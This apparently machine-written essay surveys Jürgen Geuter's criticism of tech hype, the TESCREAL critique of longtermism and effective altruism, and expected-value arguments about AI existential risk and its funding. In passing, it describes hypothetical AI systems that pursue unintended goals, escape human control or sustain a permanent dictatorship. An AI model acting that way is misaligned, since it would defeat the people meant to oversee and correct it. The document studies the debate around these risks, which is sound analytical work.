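# Jürgen Geuter on longtermism, effective altruism and existential-risk framings of AI

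## Who Jürgen Geuter is and what they criticise

Jürgen Geuter, who writes and speaks as tante, is a Berlin-based technology critic with a diploma in computer science and a minor in philosophy. For the past decade, Geuter has written about what technology companies promise and how those promises affect politics and working life. As the market has changed, Geuter's targets have moved from blockchain to the metaverse and now to generative AI. Geuter's criticism of AI includes the warnings that it may one day subjugate humanity. This criticism touches on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and longtermism, a moral view that developed largely within it, because their adherents have done much to spread those warnings.

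### The ideas in dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources. In *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"), a German essay on the thinking behind recent fears of AI, Müller traces the movement's roots to the early work of the philosopher Peter Singer. Müller says it took shape only after economists began testing aid projects empirically, which made it possible to rank charities by what they achieve for their cost.

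Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral concerns today. Defenders such as William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, argue that future people matter morally, that there may be a very large number of them, and that what we do now can make their lives better or worse. Strong longtermism puts influencing the long-term future ahead of all other moral priorities. In practice, someone who holds only the weaker view can still give most of their money to malaria prevention.

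An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Humanity could lose that potential even if people survive, for instance under a permanent worldwide tyranny. AI became a main concern of longtermists because they saw it as an existential risk. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody could then correct it. Unlike an asteroid strike, this danger seemed fairly near, and a small number of researchers and donors seemed able to influence it.

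The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism, are among the best-known critics of this outlook. Geuter is harder to classify because they name neither effective altruism nor longtermism in the sources used here, which therefore give no direct evidence of what they think of either as a doctrine. The main source for their views on AI is Geuter's *KI* (2024), an article in the German journal PROKLA with the English title "AI: The Innovation That Isn't?". The sources on blockchain and the metaverse are Geuter's written answers to a parliamentary committee, *Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“* (2022), and the minutes of the hearing, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 24. Sitzung* (2022). The rest are the free part of a magazine interview,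 the announcements of two talks and the slides of a third. Geuter's blog, tante.cc, is not among the sources. The sources do contain a short argument about predictions of an AI apocalypse and a much longer one, which Geuter first developed in criticising blockchain, about people who answer present problems with future possibilities.

### A critic inside the industry

Elevate's *Jürgen Geuter / tante (de)* (2024), the speaker page for a 2024 panel on AI and democracy, describes Geuter as a "de-evangelist and luddite" with no remaining tie to academia. Software companies employ "evangelists" to win developers over to their products, and a de-evangelist does the reverse. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Critics who use the name today usually mean that they judge a machine by its effect on the people who have to work with it. The page also lists ZEIT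 Online, Spiegel Online, the technology site Golem and the journal boundary 2 among the places that have published Geuter's writing.

Geuter also works in technology. The Silbersalz Festival biography *Jürgen Geuter* describes a research director at a studio for spatial media who conceives, builds and tests new systems. At the time of the 2022 hearing, the studio was ART+COM, which Geuter said had been making its own virtual-reality hardware for more than 20 years. Geuter is also a founding member of the Otherwise Network, which brings together experts from different fields to work on the changes that digital technology has caused. Geuter advises NGOs, political parties and the Bundestag, the German parliament.

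Geuter's politics are openly left-wing. Tactical Tech's *Jürgen Geuter* (2025), announcing a talk for an international non-profit, gives Geuter's self-description as "comm(un)ist, feminist, antifascist, and luddite". Geuter has a forearm tattoo of a line from the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci about pessimism of the intellect and optimism of the will.

### Blockchain and the metaverse

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Geuter was one of nine experts who spoke to the Bundestag's digital committee at a hearing on "Web 3.0 and Metaverse". He had already given evidence on blockchain in 2018. A blockchain is a database that many computers keep jointly and from which nobody can delete an entry. Web3 was the plan to run much of the internet's business on such databases and turn every digital object into a tradable token. The metaverse was to be a lasting virtual world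 that users entered through a headset.

In the written answers, Geuter treats Web3 as a political project before a technical one. They write that its ideology rests on denying that politics may shape the economy, and that its technology exists to get around regulation. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had earlier financed Facebook and Twitter and were now financing Web3, so it was not the grassroots revolt against the big platforms that its supporters described. Geuter proposes that an exchange that swaps money for tokens should need a banking licence, and that anyone selling a token to the public should have the same duties as a seller of shares. Critics had long attacked blockchains for the electricity they use, but Geuter acknowledged to the committee that the energy problem was as good as solved for Web3 after the Ethereum network changed its method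 in September 2022.

Geuter's answer to a question from Anke Domscheit-Berg, a member for the Left party, is the part of the hearing most relevant to later arguments about AI. Domscheit-Berg asked about the claim that blockchain was still in its infancy and shouldn't be judged by its current effects. According to the Bundestag minutes, Geuter replied that it is extremely convenient to talk about things that could be. By that logic, Geuter said, the state should give Geuter several million euros because Geuter's cooking might one day save the world. Geuter argued that such talk lets people avoid dealing with what exists now, as when victims of crypto fraud are told that it's a shame their retirement savings are gone, but perhaps the future will be quite nice. Geuter also cited the crypto exchange FTX, whose collapse was in the news that week, as a scam. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had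 been one of effective altruism's largest donors, but Geuter did not draw that connection in the opening statement.

Another of the experts, Ludwig Siegele of *The Economist*, shared much of the criticism of crypto but would not write off the technology. When Siegele began reporting from Silicon Valley, people said that the internet would never work properly and would break down, but 20 years of covering technology had shown Siegele that a good deal turns out to be possible. This is a fair objection to anyone who judges inventions only by their present state, but it does not quite apply to Geuter, who accepted that public money may properly help a promising technology through the last step to becoming useful, and that virtual reality is already useful in architecture and design. Geuter objected that the internet had needed little persuasion to spread, whereas blockchain had been around for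 14 years, "a digital eternity", without producing the supply chains and identity systems that its advocates promised in 2018.

Geuter later turned this habit of mind into a method in the 2025 talk "Looking At What Is". According to Tactical Tech's announcement, debates about technology usually weigh opportunities against risks and assume that innovation, perhaps with some regulation, is the main way to a better future. Geuter proposed to start instead from a system's actual properties and its effects in the world. This starting point is awkward for anyone worried about an unprecedented catastrophe, which has no effects to examine yet.

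### Empty innovation

Generative AI is harder to criticise than blockchain by the 2022 test, because very large numbers of people started using it immediately. In later work, Geuter asks instead whether an invention changes what its sellers say it will change. *Empty Innovation* (tante, 2024), the announcement of a talk at the Berlin conference re:publica, applied its title to blockchain, the metaverse and the start-ups that called themselves an Uber for something else. It ended with "Let's move slow and fix stuff", an inversion of Facebook's old motto.

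The PROKLA article develops the idea most fully. Geuter distinguishes an invention, such as the assembly line, from an innovation, such as the upheaval the assembly line brought in how people worked and who held power over them. An innovation is empty when organisations adopt a fashionable invention at about the same time, see no measurable improvement, and justify the purchase on the grounds that it is innovative. One of Geuter's examples is German public authorities that suddenly wanted to run their teams by Scrum, a method for organising software developers. The current example is AI in many workplaces.

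Geuter counts machine translation, object recognition in images and help with certain steps of medical diagnosis as real innovations. The case against other uses of AI relies partly on studies of tools from 2024 and earlier. One study found up to 41 per cent more bugs in the code of developers who used AI assistance. In a trial by Australia's financial regulator, AI summaries were so poor that checking and reworking them took longer than writing a summary by hand. Models have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to what an office could buy today.

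The argument about climate and care work has held up better because it depends less on how good the models are. Geuter writes that people have known for decades how to limit climate change, by rebuilding the energy system and using less energy. The article contrasts this with a remark that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made on a panel in October 2024. As Geuter reports it, Schmidt argued that AI's energy demand has practically no limit, that we will miss the climate targets anyway, and that we should simply bet on AI solving the problem some day. AI then becomes a future "meta-innovation" that excuses people from acting now. Similarly, care homes lack staff mainly because working conditions are bad. Ministries respond by funding experiments with AI, even though a chatbot cannot wash or feed anybody.

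Geuter overstates at least one piece of the evidence. They write that in May 2024 Microsoft gave up its goal of carbon neutrality by 2030, but in the headline of the cited report, Bloomberg says only that the company's AI push "imperils" its climate goal. Somebody could also agree that the solutions are known and still think that better batteries or cheaper reactors, designed with AI, would make them easier to carry out. Geuter allows new technology this kind of supporting role but objects to treating the hope of it as a reason to wait.

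The article briefly mentions predictions of catastrophe in a passage on the extraordinary powers that people ascribe to what Geuter regards as pattern recognition. These powers range from subjugating humanity to providing a short cut to paradise. Geuter finds it absurd that the fear of subjugation comes from the firms that keep building and releasing larger systems. Most people who warn of the apocalypse also agree with those who promise salvation that AI is the greatest innovation in decades. Geuter then asks how anyone can reconcile a statistical model for recognising and generating patterns with a superhuman machine of unlimited abilities.

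Geuter's point about companies identifies a real oddity, but Geuter offers no evidence about motives, and plenty of people who fear AI have never worked for a firm that builds it. The point about shared belief is stronger. People who think AI will kill everybody and people who think it will cure every disease have both accepted the seller's description of the product, so if that description is wrong, both groups are wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on what AI systems can do now and will soon be able to do, and an article from 2024 is dated evidence on that question. Geuter neither argues that a catastrophe is impossible nor estimates its probability.

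### Power and known answers

A month after the PROKLA article appeared, Geuter spoke in Vienna on how the old promises of open innovation get in our way. The slides, tante's *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* (2025) ("Don't believe everything you believe"), are little more than headings, but some are blunt enough to be clear without the talk. Geuter calls transparency without power "bullshit", and even harmful, and insists that means are not ends. Geuter then cites Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", a classic essay on how technical objects can embody political arrangements, and asks which political values are built into our mental tools and whether we want to rebuild those tools.

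In *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("In the end AI means more work"), a September 2026 interview with the economics magazine *Surplus* about AI in German companies, Geuter (2026) disputes the assumption that adopting AI always makes a business more productive. The interviewer, Elena Winter, began by asking whether Geuter was an optimist. Geuter mentioned their Gramsci tattoo and said that we know, for example, what we could do about the climate crisis and how to organise social security and health care better. Geuter said that these answers exist even though many people dislike them, and described democracy as working together for better solutions.

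## Longtermism and effective altruism as ideologies of a tech elite

Geuter asks who gains from each new technology. Gebru and Torres ask the same about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), and answer that effective altruism and longtermism are part of the ideology of a small, very rich group. An ideology here is a set of beliefs that presents one group's interests as everyone's.

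People who make this case often treat three claims as one. The historical claim is that the movements share members, ideas and ancestors, including the eugenicists of the early 20th century. Texts, mailing lists and biographies can show whether this is true. The sociological claim is that wealthy technologists fund the movements and benefit from them. Grant records can prove the funding, but proving the benefit requires showing that the donors would be worse off if the ideas had never spread. The moral claim is that the movements' conclusions are wrong, and historical and financial records can't establish that without an argument about what people owe one another.

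### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to avoid repeatedly listing the affiliations of everyone they wrote about. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had joined in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with the leading modern cosmist, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

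Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human bodies and minds. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians are transhumanists who expect an AI to improve itself until it far exceeds us. Cosmists want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, who gathered around the blog LessWrong, try to reason better, and many of them decided that AI was the most important subject to think about. Effective altruism added the aim of doing the most good, and longtermism combined the earlier themes into one view of what the future should hold.

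Transhumanism is the link to eugenics. Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenicists. The first tried to improve the "human stock" over generations by controlling who had children. The second hopes to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

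*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four properties that Gebru and Torres find across the bundle's movements: shared ancestors and members, a quasi-religious story about how history ends, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, the paper cites the community's preoccupation with IQ and some members' support for Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. It also quotes Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100.

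The story that AGI will bring the end of history has two versions. In one, AGI shares our values, cures disease, abolishes suffering and carries our descendants to the stars. In the other, it does not share our values, and the default outcome is doom. Gebru and Torres call these "two sides of the same coin", because both make AGI the most important thing anyone could work on. A person who believes both has a reason to build AGI before somebody less careful does. A company building it can then describe itself as a safety organisation while releasing products that nobody can test properly. Engineers test a bridge or a diagnostic tool against a defined job, but a machine meant to do everything has none. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

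Torres makes the causal claim most boldly in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast on the *First Monday* papers. Torres says that profit explains what most companies do, but at most half of what the leading AI companies do. Google bought DeepMind to make money, but Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had co-founded it because they already believed that superintelligence would be the pivotal moment in human history. Torres adds that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now.

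The evidence for shared membership is good, and Torres spent about ten years in the movement. The claim that AGI would not otherwise be on the agenda is much weaker. Globaia's own timeline includes the 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI. That proposal already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities", two years before Huxley's essay and decades before any of the organised groups in the bundle. Gebru and Torres can reply that researchers had largely dropped this ambition after repeated failures, and that singularitarians and transhumanists revived it when it was unfashionable. This is plausible and explains who founded the laboratories and when, but it doesn't show that nobody else would have tried once computers became fast enough.

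### Who pays and who gains

Much of the funding is documented. Globaia, following the paper, reports that the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong. Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, granted OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. The guide needs to be read with some care, because the $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant it lists under Musk's company xAI went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

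These sums also include both investments and donations. Bankman-Fried's companies bought a stake in Anthropic, which could make a profit whether or not the buyer believed in longtermism. A donation to Yudkowsky's institute is better evidence of belief but worse evidence of self-interest, since the institute now campaigns against building superintelligence at all.

Funding can shape a field even when the recipients don't adopt the funder's views. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the AI safety community, tells Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's fund paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching, and that some of them treated this as a grant like any other without asking about the project behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, says that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.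 He worries about what a legislator's office never hears because somebody else paid for the adviser.

It is less clear what the donors gain. Torres's early essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) described longtermism as a secular religion that justifies "the social preferences of elites". It opened with Tallinn's remark that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Critics of AI safety quoted in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offer a psychological explanation. They argue that biased algorithms mostly hurt minorities, so extinction is the only AI harm a rich person can expect to suffer personally.

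That explanation may be right about some people, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of ideology. Everyone has an interest in not dying, so if the danger is real, a billionaire who pays to reduce it serves a general interest, whatever the motive. The charge holds only if the danger is imaginary or the remedy favours the donors, for instance by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies that call themselves responsible. Torres has made the second argument, which is better because it does not depend on knowing the probability of extinction.

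### Torres and Geuter in the German debate

In April 2023, the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org published *"An odd and peculiar ideology"*, a long interview by Menhard with Torres, then a doctoral candidate in Hanover. Torres said that longtermism makes present suffering look trivial. Torres also feared that it could lead to violence, because utopian movements have killed people who stood between them and paradise, and a convinced longtermist might do the same with an astronomically good future at stake.

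Torres also objected that the utilitarianism popular among longtermists treats people as containers for happiness, so that more containers are always better. This is an objection to utilitarianism, and Torres concedes in the Truthdig conversation that effective altruists and even longtermists need not be utilitarians. The argument about violence is more general, but it applies to any politics that promises a great deal, including revolutionary politics. It gives longtermists a reason to accept firm limits on what they may do for the future, and many already say they do.

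The PROKLA article and the evidence to the Bundestag do not mention TESCREAL either, so a comparison with Gebru and Torres has to rest on Geuter's views on power and innovation. The closest match is the observation that prophets of doom and prophets of salvation both believe AI is extraordinarily powerful, much like Gebru and Torres's description of the two camps as two sides of the same coin. The uses of AI that Geuter accepts as real innovations, such as machine translation, are also the sort of bounded tools that Gebru and Torres recommend.

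Geuter and Torres also both distrust claims to speak for everyone. In the slides for the Vienna talk, Geuter asks who gets the most out of free licences and, under a heading on the "global village", calls belief in a single world colonial. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres accuse the builders of AGI of using the language of "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Geuter and Torres also both draw on Langdon Winner, from whom Torres borrows the idea of "reverse adaptation", in which people start judging themselves by the standards they use for machines, such as speed and reliability.

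Geuter explains Web3 mainly through investors who wanted to escape regulation, and AI at work mainly through managers who copy each other. These explanations rely on money and fashion and don't need a history of the ideas behind them. Torres thinks such explanations miss at least half of the story of AGI. Most of Geuter's case against the AI industry would still hold if Torres's history turned out to be wrong.

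Other German critics have adopted only parts of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reject "longtermist abstractions" as a basis for policy but say that they take long-term risks from AI seriously. In the left-wing magazine *Jacobin*, Kremers (2026) argues in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt* ("Why Rainer Mühlhoff's AI fascism thesis does not convince") that anyone who lumps cyberlibertarians and neoreactionaries together cannot explain why the tech elite is moving to the right. Kremers is criticising a bestseller by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, but the same objection to grouping ideologies too freely could also be made against the TESCREAL acronym.

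### Does the label explain anything?

An idea can be true even if its origins are ugly or its backers are rich. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concepts of correlation and regression, and nobody rejects a drug trial for using them. Gebru and Torres can answer that they offer the history to explain why so many people treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and that the discriminatory attitudes persist. This is a fair but partial answer. Racism in a movement is a reason to condemn the racism and to check whose welfare the movement's calculations leave out, but showing that AI cannot escape human control requires arguments about AI itself.

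Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The seven movements certainly disagree. A donor who buys mosquito nets through an effective altruist charity may have no interest in mind uploading, and Singer's 1972 essay on famine, an early inspiration for effective altruism, has nothing to do with transhumanism. Gebru says in the Truthdig conversation that the "REAL" part of the acronym, from rationalism to longtermism, does not have to be transhumanist, and suggests that the common thread is the urge to maximise some kind of utility. Since Torres treats utilitarianism as optional, the two have together given up both doctrines that might have united all seven movements. The movements still have an overlap of people and a history of influence, but these amount to much less than a shared creed.

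The critics have a better reply when they narrow the claim to people who expect AGI. Torres says that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky share a vision of a digital, spacefaring, immortal future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) supports a version of this, describing a camp of experts who disagree publicly about when AGI will come and whether it will be good, but agree that it is on the horizon and urgent. The paper traces this outlook largely to singularitarianism. But people who share a forecast can still want opposite laws. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can either reinforce faith in technology, by presenting AGI as necessary for humanity's future, or provide grounds for criticising that faith.

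Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want development slowed or stopped, which is a problem for a theory that their fear drives the race. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* responds that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hide a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. Even if they do hope for a posthuman future, a ban on superintelligence would bind Google and OpenAI just as firmly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, gives a stronger response. It argues that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from building AGI, despite temporary calls for a halt, and spurs them to get there first. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI about three months later. This argument fits the founders of AI companies well, but not campaigners who have never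 built a model and want nobody else to build one.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies themselves asked for a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and Axios reports in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

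Some critics suspect that the warnings serve other purposes. Sander (2026) calls them a diversion by Anthropic and the threat of extinction ridiculous in *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* ("Yes, AI will kill us all. But not the way you think"), a *taz* newspaper column. Wallens (2026) reads tech leaders' warnings as cover for reactionary aims in *Red Lines*. Duran (2026), introducing an interview with Gebru in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

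In October, ntv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) ("Behind the dangers of a superintelligence lies a totalitarian ideology") said that AI companies reject state regulation despite their apocalyptic warnings. Amodei's November plan seems to conflict with that claim, because it asks for binding law. The plan fits better with Torres's suspicion of remedies that suit the people proposing them, because companies that can afford assessments and outside testers would keep building under rules that one of them had drafted. Geuter's 2024 complaint about firms that fear subjugation by AI yet keep releasing larger systems still has some force, though these firms now say they want a law to slow them down.

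Defenders of the AI safety movement can point out that it has powerful opponents. A good part of the tech elite and its friends in government reject longtermism, which complicates the claim that it is that elite's ideology. *P(doom)*, an article in a London student newspaper (Mathur, 2026), describes a 16 September post from an account linked to the Department of War, which declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Left-wing critics make a similar charge against AI companies, but Sacks favours faster AI development.

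The statement of 18 November, organised by the Center for AI Safety, complicates matters further. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 pause letter.

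Gebru and Torres could fairly say that the statement repeats their own complaint about companies that present building AGI as a safety project. They could add that accelerationists and safety researchers signed together because they had always belonged to the same movement. The episode fits the funding argument less well. The Center for AI Safety had taken its grant from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The Center still publicly attacked Anthropic shortly before the company's stock market launch.

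Torres treats the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers as a dispute within a single ideology. If their cooperation also counts as evidence for that ideology, nothing they do could count against the "one family" reading. The signers also did not need a shared philosophy, since people can distrust the same company for opposite reasons. The companies' lobbying would be a better test of the elite-interest argument, because a compulsory wait between models would delay their own products, and they can either support that requirement in Congress or try to weaken it.

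## Whether possible future harms can outweigh present ones

Longtermism's central argument needs to be answered on its merits, regardless of who funds the movement. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful version in *The case for strong longtermism*. They ask whether a society with money to spend should buy mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or try to improve the far future, meaning everything from about a century from now onwards.

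### The argument and its numbers

The argument starts from the claim that people count equally whenever they live. Most of us would accept this about a child who falls ill in the year 3000. Extinction is a harder case, because it would leave nobody in 3000 to harm. To count people who would never be born as a loss, Greaves and MacAskill assume, at least to begin with, that the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone in it. Some philosophers reject this because they think extra happy people do not make a world better. On their view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions who never exist add nothing to the loss. Greaves and MacAskill think their case also holds under other theories of population. One of their scenarios, a dictatorship that uses AI to keep power for as long as civilisation lasts, would harm future people who do exist.

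The paper's most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. It assumes that humanity lasts a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century. The main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and conscious computers. The estimates are so large because they are averages across possible futures. An even chance of having no future only halves the average, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the cautious estimate by 100.

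The argument also depends on our being able to change the far future in a way we can foresee. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, but Greaves and MacAskill answer that extinction is permanent, so the benefit of making it less likely does not fade. The final premise is that we should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

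In a hypothetical case, a government can fund either a health programme that is certain to save 10⁶ lives or a safety programme that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the safety programme saves an expected 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ lives, 100 times as many as the health programme. If it cuts the risk by only one in a billion, it saves an expected 10⁵ lives, a tenth as many. The two programmes are equal at one in 100 million. Nobody can measure whether a real programme cuts the risk by more or less than that, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

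As the table shows, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the expected number of lives that $100 saves depends on how many future people there are. The same amount spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives.

| What the $100 helps to pay for | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
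| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the cautious estimate, nets save more lives per dollar than asteroid detection or pandemic preparation. Only AI safety saves more than nets, by a factor of 4,000, but it has the weakest evidence of all, and Greaves and MacAskill say none of it is hard quantitative evidence. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 per cent instead, $100 would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than nets would. They call that combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

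The estimates also date from a time when Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation that made AI risk a priority, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. By 2025, according to Loi and colleagues, it had put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another $100 may therefore achieve less now than it would have then, though the danger may also have grown.

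### Tiny probabilities

Geuter's joke about asking the state to fund cooking that might save the world was about blockchain, but it also neatly illustrates a problem that philosophers call fanaticism. If we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, a big enough promised benefit can outweigh any modest good deed, however unlikely that benefit is.

Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

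The first of Greaves and MacAskill's two replies to the charge of fanaticism relies on work by Beckstead and Thomas, who imagine a chain of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must also refuse some single step along the way, where the chance falls only slightly and no prize, however large, makes up for it, which seems too timid. Because a rule that avoids fanaticism has odd results too, Greaves and MacAskill tentatively stay with expected value.

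Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities aren't all that small. On their figures, spending $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. That is larger than the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bike ride, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for that. But the cycling risk is known from counting deaths, whereas the one in 100,000 comes from multiplying two guesses. The reply also works better for governments than for individuals. At the same rate, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion, which Greaves and MacAskill concede may be too small to act on.

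Critics of "false precision" focus on those guesses. Loi and colleagues object that a poll of AI researchers collects personal judgements about something that has never happened, which are then treated as frequencies in the calculation. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that such calculations were very widespread. One paper speculated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that figures like this give their authors an authority that a careful verbal account would not. Almost none of the papers discussed what a runaway AI would depend on, such as chips, energy and investment.

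This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a government can't avoid the judgement by not giving one. If it spends nothing on AI risk, it is acting as if the danger were small or the available remedies useless. It is more honest to use the numbers to show where the conclusion changes, as the illustrative case does, and then argue about which side of that point we are on.

### Known remedies and living people

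Geuter told *Surplus* that known answers to problems such as the climate crisis are unpopular. He was not talking about longtermism, but someone else could use the remark to argue that a society that leaves known remedies unused should not spend its effort on dangers that may never arrive.

A longtermist would probably reply that an unpopular remedy might also fail. The health programme in the illustrative case was certain to save a million lives, whereas a plan to rebuild the energy system saves nobody unless a majority accepts it. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence could also make the same objection, since they think that they, too, have a known answer (don't build it) that powerful people dislike.

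A simpler reply leaves out future generations. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now. Suppose that only they count and that the catastrophe would kill all of them, about eight billion people. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 80,000 expected lives, while spending it on bed nets would save 250,000, about three times as many. But if the risk is 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, and the money still removes 1 per cent of that risk, the AI safety work would save four million expected lives, 16 times as many as the nets.

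Nobody needs longtermism to worry about AI. Longtermism's conclusions matter most when the risk is low, because then AI safety takes priority over mosquito nets only if we count the enormous number of future people. A critic who refutes longtermism therefore still has to show anyone who puts the risk at 5 per cent that it is much lower, or that spending on AI safety would do nothing to reduce it.

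### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction claim is that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People often present the claim as obvious, but it is a causal claim that could be false.

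Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the claim into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

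Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains the increase better than warnings of doom do. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The researchers do accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing about a system that escapes control.

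Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. Much of the evidence is that attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. That doesn't rule out the claim in dispute, which is that present harms would otherwise have received *more* attention. Bareis and colleagues write that resources spent on one future inevitably come at the expense of something else. This is true of any fixed budget, but it doesn't tell us what received less in this case.

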